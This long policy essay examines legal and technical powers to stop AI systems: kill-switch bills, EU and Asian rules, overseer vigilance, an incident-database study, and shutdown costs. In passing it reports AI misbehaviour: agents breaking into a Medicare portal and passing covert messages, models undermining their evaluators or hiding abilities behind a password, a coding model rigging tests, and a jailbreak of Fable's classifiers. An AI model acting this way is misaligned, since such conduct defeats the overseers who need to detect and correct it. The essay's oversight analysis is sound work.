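The authority has a more preventive power over systems that were already running when the law took effect. These systems have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authority can request that a system be stopped if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred. This power therefore expires in March 2027 for most older systems and in September 2027 for the rest. The EU's exemption for older systems, by contrast, has no general end date.

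Perez counts only the Korean power and this temporary Vietnamese one as risk triggers independent of the regulated firm. Article 82 of the EU Act seems to be a third, since it also depends on an authority's own finding of risk and applies specifically when the firm has complied. It is slower than the Korean power because the authority must first evaluate the system and consult other public bodies.

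### The AI Kill Switch Act

US officials have had to use laws made for other purposes, as when export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for kill switches don't make clear who would use them, what they would shut off and when this would be justified.

Perez considers U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system. According to the sponsor's draft of July 2026, it covers systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The homeland security secretary would have to update these definitions every year.

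Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users and shut the system down. The secretary could order such measures after determining that one of the draft's four kinds of "covered incident" has occurred.

| Incident | Does it require harm? | What officials would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Yes | That the system caused the harm |
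| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down | No | That the shutdown did not fail through an ordinary fault |
| Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No | What the system hid |
| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | No | Which goal the system is pursuing |

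The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The draft bill is narrower because it requires the secretary to find that an incident has already happened. But three of the four kinds of incident can happen before anyone is hurt, so the secretary could still act before a disaster.

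These three require more judgement than counting deaths. Loss of control is especially broad. If a coding model rigs its tests instead of repairing the program, it is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended, and the secretary could order a response. The response would have to be proportionate, which is probably the main protection against a shutdown over something so minor.

Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. Once the secretary issued an order, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail and the company could turn to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

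All four incidents must occur outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model. The exclusion may not cover the whole breach, because the draft's definition of "red-teaming", a form of adversarial testing, requires a controlled environment. Lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the open internet. The revenue condition leaves a clearer gap, because it would exempt a company whose powerful model earned little last year, no matter how dangerous the model is.

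In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

Other federal proposals have not become law either. According to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, the Senate in September blocked Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to install a means for people to shut down their systems. The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct a federal standards institute to develop ways to identify agents, monitor them and revoke their access. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told NBC News that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and argued that lawmakers should require monitoring instead.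 Somebody would still need authority to act on the evidence that monitoring produced.

### California, New York and Britain

California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown". The shutdown would have covered the model, its training and every derivative under the developer's control. Developers would have chosen the conditions for a shutdown themselves, but they would have had to describe them in advance, when they had no particular incident to excuse. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

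The laws that followed require developers to report safety incidents. Under California's S.B. 53, developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. Both laws require disclosure to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

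As Perez notes, neither law specifies what the office should do with a report or gives anyone power to interrupt the model. The reports could still prompt a developer to act, or help a court or legislature later. Even this use is not secure, because the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would have barred states from imposing new incident-reporting duties in the form first introduced. A revised outline of 19 November would keep more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast.

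On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order to accelerate independent oversight and, in the announcement's words, "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". The wording implies that the switch does not yet exist. Feldgoise and colleagues include the order among recent moves to require such switches. They advise anyone drafting such rules to ask which intervention would halt an incident with the least disruption, who controls it, and how to verify that it worked. Disconnecting one chip and disconnecting a whole data centre both count as a kill switch, but an official would need far stronger grounds for the second.

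Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch that same month. The headline comes from a warning that Britain would still be at the mercy of systems "created in the US". This is a fair objection to relying on a national switch to control foreign laboratories, but a weaker one to a power to stop a system's use in Britain, since a British hospital can switch off a scan-reading tool wherever its developer is based.

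### Fixed thresholds and open standards

A threshold of ten deaths can delay a stop, even if it seems easy to apply. If a fault in a medical AI system kills one patient a week, the tenth death comes in week ten, and officials may not learn of it until week twelve if the company takes the full 15 days to report it. If the system instead kills a hundred people in a single accident, the threshold permits a stop only after all of them have died, though the stop can still prevent a second accident.

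Applying even this threshold takes expertise. Officials would have to show that the system caused the deaths, which is difficult because a patient who dies after a wrong diagnosis was already ill and might have died anyway. The deaths might also be spread across ten hospitals, one at each, so someone would have to collect the cases and recognise what they have in common.

An open standard permits an earlier stop. Under Article 26(5), a hospital can suspend a tool when it has "reason to consider" that the tool may present a risk, without waiting for proof of harm. It can therefore act on low odds, as in the earlier example, where stopping was worthwhile once the chance of harm exceeded about 2 per cent. An official who must first determine that an incident "has occurred" cannot act on such odds unless the early warning sign itself counts as an incident.

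The same openness lets a deployer who knows little or has money at stake find reasons to continue. A hospital that depends on the tool to keep its waiting list short may dismiss two missed tears as bad luck. Open standards therefore work better when the person who applies them has access to the evidence and does not lose by stopping. Under Article 82 a public authority decides, and it does not lose by stopping, but its access to the evidence depends on what deployers and providers report.

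Lawmakers can also require a halt when a warning sign reaches a fixed threshold, before the harm occurs. California's PAUSE Act, a 2026 bill that failed, would have applied this approach to companion chatbots. If a user credibly expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop conversing until a human moderator working for the company that ran it had reviewed the case. Someone would still have had to judge whether each expression was credible, but the halt would not have depended on a suicide attempt.

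Such a rule works only where experts already know which signs precede the harm. They often do not know this for new kinds of failure, and then only an open standard can justify an early stop. Perez proposes that credible evidence from a deployer should oblige the authority to decide by a deadline. This would help, because the hospital would not have to prove that the tool was dangerous and the provider could not settle the question alone. The authority would still need staff able to judge the evidence.

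## Do people who can stop a machine do so in time?

The right to stop a system prevents harm only if someone uses it in time. People may leave a harmful system running because they don't know anything is wrong, or because they know and still don't act. Better information helps in the first case. In the second, they may need a firmer rule, or protection from blame if the stop turns out to have been unnecessary.

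### Watching a system that rarely fails

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, follows a 2024 paper by Langer and colleagues in treating the overseer's work as signal detection, a search for cues that a system is behaving badly. The cues have to be accessible and arrive in time, and the overseer has to notice them. Poor interfaces, too little time, inattention, weak motivation and gaps in training can all make detection harder.

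Signal detection theory is useful here because it separates the ability to recognise danger from the willingness to act on it. In its simplest version, every run of a system gives the overseer some impression of danger. Impressions from harmless runs follow a bell curve, and impressions from harmful runs follow the same curve shifted upwards. The size of the shift, in standard deviations, is the overseer's sensitivity, written d′. The overseer stops a run whenever the impression exceeds a personal threshold. If h is the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

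d′ = z(h) − z(f),

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. Three imaginary overseers show the difference. The last column uses the earlier example, in which one run in a hundred does harm and the harm is 50 times the benefit of a good run.

| Overseer | Harmful runs stopped | Harmless runs stopped | d′ | Gain per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell the runs apart | 20% | 20% | 0 | −0.10 |
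| Can tell them apart, but stops only when almost certain | 20% | 0.1% | 2.25 | 0.10 |
| Has the same ability, but stops more readily | 87% | 13% | 2.25 | 0.31 |

The first two overseers both let 80 per cent of harmful runs continue. Training might help the first, but the second already has the ability and would triple the gain by lowering the threshold. The two differ in how they treat harmless runs, so nobody can tell them apart by looking only at harmful ones.

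Experiments suggest that people are less able and less willing to stop a machine in practice than their job descriptions imply. The most recent evidence on attention comes from exercises in which AI models tried to undermine the people checking them. Perez, citing 2024 work by Benton and colleagues, reports that the models succeeded as much because the evaluators grew more trusting and less attentive as because of their own skill. The evaluators were there to catch misbehaviour, so their situation was close to a real overseer's.

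Automation bias affects experts too. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists evaluated 50 mammograms, with an AI system suggesting a category for each on a standard scale. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. They read mammograms professionally, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain the whole drop, and they often seem not to have used the knowledge they had. But the study tested only whether they would reject a suggestion, and they had no option to switch the system off. A radiologist who accepts one bad suggestion might still demand that the hospital suspend the tool after seeing many of them.

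In classic work on vigilance in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour, though the task required no expertise and the jumps were as easy to see at the end as at the beginning. Perez applies this finding to an overseer with a stop button, who watches a process that seldom needs intervention. If one run in a hundred does harm and each run takes ten minutes to watch, an overseer will wait almost 17 hours, on average, between harmful runs.

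Overseers may also have reasons to keep their threshold for intervening high. According to EDPS, operators may decline to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge a system that works with specialised data. These motives are hard to observe from outside. EDPS cites police officers in Durham, England, who frequently followed an algorithm's assessment of how likely a suspect was to reoffend, even though they made the final decision. They may have been deferring to the algorithm, but their decisions would have looked the same if they had thought about each case and agreed with it.

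### Pilots with a rule to follow

A clear rule should help a skilled person who hesitates. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing and climb away (a "go-around") if the approach is unstable, for instance because the aircraft is too fast, descending too steeply or out of line with the runway. Under this rule, pilots don't have to predict whether the landing would end badly.

Flight crews seldom abandon an unstable approach, even though they have the training, the controls and an explicit instruction to do so. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report by Blajev and Curtis, which found that only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches end in the required go-around.

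This 3 per cent is not a hit rate in the earlier sense, because most unstable approaches presumably end in a safe landing. If pilots go around mainly when the danger is greatest, they prevent more than 3 per cent of the accidents that unstable approaches would otherwise cause. But the safe landings also help explain why pilots ignore the rule. A pilot who has continued 20 unstable approaches and landed safely each time has learned that continuing works. Such experience is misleading when accidents are rare and severe, and overseers of a mostly reliable AI system will have a lot of it.

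Perez classes these cases as failures of decision, which is probably right for many of them, but some crews may have been too busy to notice that they had crossed a limit. The industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. These warnings alert crews that haven't noticed and put pressure on those that have, so they could work even if nobody learns which problem was the main one.

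The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when pilots lack the knowledge as well. Its flight-control software, called MCAS, sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. EDPS reports that pilots came to distrust it but hesitated or struggled to override it in emergencies, and that this contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. The causes it lists are poor training, too little information about how the software worked, and overreliance on automation. The first two explain the difficulty better, because people who distrust a system are hardly relying on it.

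### Riders beside an escalator

People sometimes fail to press even an escalator's red stop button. On 27 February 2026, shortly before 5 a.m., a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for over 20 minutes without using the marked stop button. A transit authority employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

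Perez, who draws on press reports of the case, notes that most of these riders used the staircase alongside. Two people pulled at the man briefly and then moved on. The first call for help came after about 20 minutes. At least the two who pulled at him understood that he was in trouble, but they did not stop the machine. They may not have known that there was a button, may not have thought of it, or may have felt that using it was somebody else's job.

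General indifference is not a good explanation for what happened at Davis station. Perez cites a study by Philpot and colleagues (2020), which examined camera footage of public conflicts from several countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten cases. A street fight differs from an accident on an almost empty escalator, but the comparison suggests that the Davis case is unusual.

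After the death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to press the emergency button. In July 2026 the same escalator trapped a second person, and this time someone stopped it within about two minutes. That is encouraging, and it is what one would expect if the February riders were willing to help but did not think of the button. But it is a single case, and the press had reported the death widely, so people at that station had reason to be alert even without the campaign. Whoever stopped the escalator may also have been more decisive than the February riders.

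Washington's transit authority once made the opposite choice. It did not publicise its escalators' stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider. The authority had accepted a lower hit rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, which was a poor choice because anyone can see the hazard and stopping an escalator is usually safe.

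### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The trading firm Knight Capital had skilled staff, full authority over its systems and a strong financial reason to stop a malfunction quickly. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update made its order-routing system send millions of unintended orders to US stock markets for about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order suggests that the staff did not understand what was happening. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 automated emails that pointed to the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Once the losses began, technicians tried to find and repair the fault while trading continued. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly. This made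 things worse, because those servers then began to run the same defective old code as the eighth.

Stopping Knight's system would have required less knowledge than repairing it. The technicians had to find out which code was faulty and on which servers before they could repair it, but anyone who recognised that the firm was trading enormous quantities of shares no customer had ordered knew enough to stop it. The staff's expertise may have drawn them towards diagnosis. A rule to stop orders once they passed some volume, and explain them afterwards, would have made the diagnosis less urgent.

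### What happened in 1,213 AI incidents

These cases are vivid, but they were not chosen to be typical. Perez has made the broadest attempt to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents from 2003 onwards. Perez set aside 80 to develop his method and excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

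| Outcome | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No stop: one was available but nobody used it | 340 | 28.0% |
| No stop: the legal or institutional authority was missing | 506 | 41.7% |
| No stop: the technology was missing | 126 | 10.4% |
| Stopped by a company or other private organisation | 76 | 6.3% |
| Stopped by an administrative or executive order | 58 | 4.8% |
| Stopped by a court | 41 | 3.4% |
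| Stopped by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 2.8% |
| Stopped by a technical cut-off built into the system | 32 | 2.6% |

In 972 incidents, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from what people usually call a kill switch. Typical stops were Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts, and California's suspension of Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars. Almost none of the failures happened because a machine resisted being stopped. Perez found two such incidents, involving a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer and a chatbot, Grok, that its operators at first failed to correct.

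Even some of the stops came late. Perez counts the grounding of the 737 MAX as a stop that was available and used, though regulators acted only after the second crash. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the European regulator on 12 March and the US regulator on 13 March. The grounding may have prevented a third crash, but it came too late for the passengers on the two flights that crashed. The share of incidents in which someone stopped the system in time to protect the people it harmed is therefore below 20 per cent.

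Perez also classifies stops inconsistently. In 2016, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall collided with a small child, and the mall took its robots out of use within days. Perez records no stop, because the harm was already complete. But he does record one for Uber, which suspended its tests of self-driving cars in 2018 after a car had killed a pedestrian, although that harm was also complete.

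### How far to trust the coding

Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify every incident from the reports, using the same written instructions. In 80 per cent of incidents, the models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed in only 60 per cent on whether a stop would have been feasible. When they disagreed, Perez either decided the case himself or applied rules he had fixed in advance.

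Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance, particularly because most incidents had no stop. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models reached 0.46 on the stop and 0.32 on feasibility. Perez points out that such scores look low when one answer dominates. But the score for the stop had reached 0.77 in his last trial, on incidents not used to write the instructions, so the method worked less well on the full set than the trials had suggested. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models agreed and changed the result in five.

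These doubts do not change the finding that most systems kept running. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, 82.6 per cent had no stop. If Perez had settled the disputed cases the other way, the overall share without a stop would have risen from 80 to about 86 per cent.

One of Perez's rules has a larger effect on the split between missing authority and missing technology. Under this rule, both models had to count harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a lack of legal authority. Both cited the rule in 249 of the 506 incidents put down to missing authority. If those 249 counted as technical gaps instead, on the ground that no reliable filter for such content exists, the share put down to missing authority would fall from 80 to 41 per cent. Leaving them out would make it 67 per cent. Missing authority is clearly common, but its four-to-one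 lead over missing technology depends on the rule.

The pattern also reverses for agentic systems, which Perez defines as those that pursue a goal over several steps and act on the world with little supervision, as a self-driving car does. Agentic systems went unstopped in 30 cases because the technology to stop them was missing, and in 5 because the authority was missing. A law that only gave someone the right to stop these systems would often not have helped, because that person would have had no means of doing so.

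A more basic difficulty is that the database consists of things that went wrong. Suppose 10,000 AI runs become dangerous and overseers quietly stop 9,000 of them before anyone is hurt. No newspaper reports those, so only the other 1,000 enter the database, and someone eventually stops 200 of them. The database would suggest that 80 per cent of dangerous runs were never stopped, when the true figure was 8 per cent. The database does include near misses, but nobody knows how many, and Perez accepts that a stop that quietly averts a harm is less likely to appear. This affects built-in cut-offs most, because one that works within a second may leave nothing to report. Their small share of the recorded stops is therefore weak evidence of how well they work.

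### Not knowing and not acting

The 340 incidents in which a stop was available but unused are not good evidence that people with the power to stop a machine fail to use it. Perez counts a stop as available if some actor could have pressed a switch or invoked a legal power, but he does not record what that actor knew. The group would include both a hospital that did not know its diagnostic tool was missing tears and one that knew but kept using the tool to shorten its waiting list.

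The group's boundary is also unclear. If a company could have shut down its own system but had no legal duty to, the incident could be classed either as having a stop available or as lacking the authority to stop. The two models disagreed on this in 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop. Where no other rule settled the matter, Perez counted the stop as available. That choice works against his own argument that law is the main gap, and it makes 340 a generous count of unused stops.

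The remaining groups may include more cases in which someone could have stopped the system but did not. In 2016, a Tesla running on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky, and the driver died. Perez codes this as missing technology, because no system at the time could have detected the hazard in real time. But the car had a brake pedal and a driver who was supposed to be watching the road. The driver did not brake, probably because they did not see the danger either. Perez attributes the long use of COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts consult on the risk of reoffending, to missing authority. But in 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered a challenge to its use in sentencing and allowed it to continue, with cautions, so that court seems to have had the authority to halt it and decided not to.

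Recoding the catalogue of harmful incidents would not solve the problem. Under signal detection theory, a researcher needs the false-alarm rate to separate overseers' ability to recognise harmful runs from their willingness to halt a run. That rate is how often they halt harmless runs, and the catalogue contains none. The researcher would also need to know what each overseer had seen, and when. Logs from a single deployer could supply both kinds of data. For example, a hospital could record each time staff suspected the tool, what they did next, and what surgeons later found.

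One pattern in Perez's data bears weakly on the question. People stopped more autonomous systems more often: in 18 per cent of incidents with non-agentic tools, 23 per cent where the system assisted a human decision, and 32 per cent where it was agentic. The data give little support to the idea that agentic systems are stopped more often because the damage they do is visible. Among systems with similar autonomy, those that caused physical harm tended to be stopped less often than others, though the difference could be due to chance. A collision is easy to see, but it may be over before anyone can react. Perez leaves open whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or the machines are more dangerous, and warns that the models were least reliable at judging autonomy.

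### The Medicare breach

Perez used a version of the database from before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show when each party involved in one of those incidents learned what had happened. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the sequence of events.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the safeguards usual in the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The research task was ordinary, and someone reading only the agent's finished answer might have noticed nothing wrong.

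| Period | Length | Who is known to have known |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Nobody, until OpenAI's security team documented the breach at some point before the period ended |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | OpenAI, whose email to the agency responsible lay unread |
| 11 to 19 September | 8 days | OpenAI and the agency's own staff |

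For most of the first period, the problem was that OpenAI did not know about the breach. It found the breach only by going back over what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The agency, Services Australia, apparently had not detected it. OpenAI knew by 12 August at the latest but did not tell the server's owner. It may have spent some of those 29 days checking its findings, but the portal's weakness remained open to anyone else who discovered it. Under monitoring targets OpenAI announced that August, its staff had 30 minutes to rule out a serious alarm before pausing the work.

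When OpenAI did write, it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and found the message on the afternoon of 11 September. Its staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email arrived. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the prime minister was angry about how long OpenAI had taken to disclose the breach.

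The direct harm seems to have been small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that nobody was believed to have accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had deleted data or kept a way back in, so there was probably no activity left to stop by the time Services Australia learned of the intrusion. The agency could have taken its portal offline at any time since June, but it did not know about the intrusion for 84 days.

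## What does a stop cost, and who can say when to start again?

Services Australia could have taken its Medicare statistics portal offline for a week without hurting many people. Other systems do harm when they stop, and the person who can stop a system may not know whether it is one of them.

On the evening of 5 July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Its engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

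The firefighters in the case Perez describes saw an obvious hazard and followed the correct procedure for it. They apparently did not know that the engine was helping to hold the train in place. Someone who stops a machine needs to know what it is keeping under control, as well as whether it is misbehaving.

### Cutting the power and shutting down in order

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 removes the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes the power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled stop, but leaves the power on. Cutting the power to a fan is harmless, because the blades slow down. If a crane is lifting a steel plate with an electromagnet, cutting the power drops the plate, so the crane should stop moving while the magnet stays on.

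A chemical plant needs a longer shutdown sequence. Suppose a reaction in a vessel gives off heat, and electric pumps circulate water to cool the vessel. Cutting the power stops the pumps, but the chemicals keep reacting. The mixture gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction, and the rising pressure may burst the vessel. Operators might instead close the valve that feeds in fresh chemicals, keep the cooling on until the temperature falls, release the remaining pressure, and only then turn off the pumps.

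Since 2017, California has required oil refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a process hazard, while the qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order one. An employee who smells gas therefore doesn't have to know the shutdown sequence. Engineers can also build the sequence into the controls, so that one button starts it. Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act seems to call for something similar, since it requires a procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". But the Act does not define a safe state or specify how to reach one.

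### Six places to halt an AI agent

Stopping an AI agent has different results at each of the six sites that Perez lists.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves running or already done |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Other software may still carry out instructions the model has issued |
| The connections to tools and services | Deployer | The agent's program may retry, switch tools or find another route |
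| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud operator | The model stays available, and someone can start the program elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The agent's program keeps running, with requests to tools already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Effects on other systems remain, and existing export controls cover buying chips, not running them |
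| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on other systems remain, and the logs may be lost or damaged |

Suppose an agent is paying 300 invoices, and after 120 payments someone notices that it is using the wrong account numbers. Stopping the model's output prevents it from composing more payments, but the agent's program may already have queued another ten. Shutting down the program's server can stop those ten if they have not yet reached the bank. Shutting down the model's servers would cut off other customers. None of these measures would recover the 120 payments already made.

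The list is not exhaustive. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a shared store of software components that they were supposed only to read. Closing that store would have been another way to interrupt them. None of the forty instruments Perez surveyed provides for halting an agent at several sites at once.

Delaying the point at which an action becomes irreversible can make stops more effective. Perez suggests holding transfers before they settle and keeping deleted files recoverable. If the bank held each payment for a day, the company could recover most or all of the 120, but every supplier would also wait a day longer for correct payments.

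People can abuse a stop that is easy to order. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. In a documented case involving an AI agent, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and told the agent to shut down. The agent did so, deleted its files and gave him its administrator privileges.

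### What a safe state could mean

A diagnostic tool that reads knee scans controls no physical equipment, so switching it off does no immediate physical damage. But its earlier readings remain in patients' records, and new patients still need a diagnosis. If the hospital receives 100 scans a day and its radiologists can read 60 without the tool, 400 will be waiting after ten days. A safe state would therefore require someone to read the urgent scans first and recheck the tool's earlier readings.

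A power grid keeps running when the AI system that controls it is stopped. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, so if demand changes while nothing is controlling the grid, protective equipment may disconnect power stations and customers. Here a safe state means that a simpler automatic controller or a trained operator has already taken over. Even then, damage the AI has already done may last. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent that allocates energy diverts power to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. After the agent is halted, the plants take several days to regain their capacity. The scenario is invented, but in September 2026 a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

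For the agent paying invoices, a safe state would mean that it can no longer reach the bank, that no payments remain in the queue, and that a reliable record shows which payments went through. Without that record, a restarted agent may repeat a payment if it stopped after the bank paid an invoice but before marking it as paid. Cutting the power is the most drastic of the six measures and the most likely to destroy the record.

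### How dependence raises the price

The earlier break-even arithmetic valued a stopped run at zero. Suppose instead that every run that does not take place causes a loss D, because people were relying on it. Stopping is then worthwhile only if the chance of harm exceeds

(B + D) / (B + L),

where B is the benefit of a harmless run and L the loss from a harmful one. The table uses the same values as before, B = 1 and L = 50.

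| Loss from each missing run (D) | Chance of harm needed to justify a stop |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 25 | 51% |
| 50 | Stopping is never better |

An alarm that is right one time in 13 easily justifies a stop when D is zero but doesn't quite justify one when D is 3. Crude signals are therefore most useful when stopping does little harm. An overseer who has only such signals loses the practical use of the stop button as other people come to depend on the system.

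D is small in a hospital with enough radiologists to take over. It grows if the hospital stops replacing those who retire, or if those who remain get out of practice. B is higher for a more useful system. Increases in D and B both raise the threshold, but they don't make the overseer any better at recognising harm.

A stop can also do harm beyond the activity it halts. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. Perez cites an estimate that roughly 60,000 jobs were lost on the Gulf Coast and that deepwater permits fell by about 71 per cent. The spill itself probably caused some of the damage, but rigs left the Gulf, and ending a moratorium does not bring them back.

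Deployers can lower D by preparing for a stop. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown that could disrupt their daily work. Perez would go further and require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments. He finds no such duty in existing law. American rules and guidance for health data, electricity and banking cover emergency operations and recovery, but none requires an organisation to be able to provide its service without AI. The AI Act mentions backup plans only as something that may help make a system robust.

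Regulators sometimes avoid the disruption of a stop by correcting a system while it runs. In 2023, the US road safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. Every car stayed on the road, and the company sent them a software update with more driver alerts and restrictions. But this approach exposes people to the fault until the correction arrives, and afterwards if the correction fails.

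### Why starting again takes more knowledge

Aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, before anyone had established the cause. The US regulator lifted its order 20 months later, after a software change, new pilot training, a review and recertification. Two crashes of the same new model in five months were enough to justify stopping, but regulators could not tell from them when it would be safe to fly again.

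By the formula above, restarting is worthwhile once the chance that the fault remains is below the threshold, which is about 2 per cent when D is zero. Suppose an overseer stopped a system because of an alarm that is right one time in 13. If every sound system passes the test for restarting, the test would have to catch at least 76 per cent of faulty ones for a pass to bring the chance of a fault below 2 per cent. Stronger evidence for the stop calls for a better test. If that evidence had shown an even chance of a fault, the test would have to catch 98 per cent of faulty systems.

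The signal that justified the stop usually can't serve as the test for restarting. A monitor that watches an agent's actions detects nothing while the agent is switched off, so a lack of alerts doesn't show that restarting is safe. Someone has to run the system under controlled conditions and judge the result. This is harder with AI models because they sometimes recognise tests. Perez cites research in which a model learned to hide an ability unless it received a secret password. Such a model could pass a restart test with its dangerous ability intact.

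Overseers can sometimes restart a system without finding the cause of the fault. In January 2013, US authorities grounded the Boeing 787 after two incidents with its lithium-ion batteries. They let it fly again once airlines had modified the battery system, before the accident investigation had finished. The changes included a steel enclosure meant to contain a battery fire however it began. Similarly, OpenAI cut off internet access before it resumed training after its September pause. Judging whether a barrier will hold is easier than judging whether the fault is gone, but it still takes engineers.

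Dependence also affects the decision to restart. With D at 10, an overseer should resume as soon as the chance of a remaining fault drops below 22 per cent. The losses that make people slow to stop a system also make them quick to restart it, and they accept more risk in both cases.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of trusted organisations. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that blocked potentially dangerous requests.

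Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the US treasury secretary about it on 11 June (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to comply, with no details of the threat.

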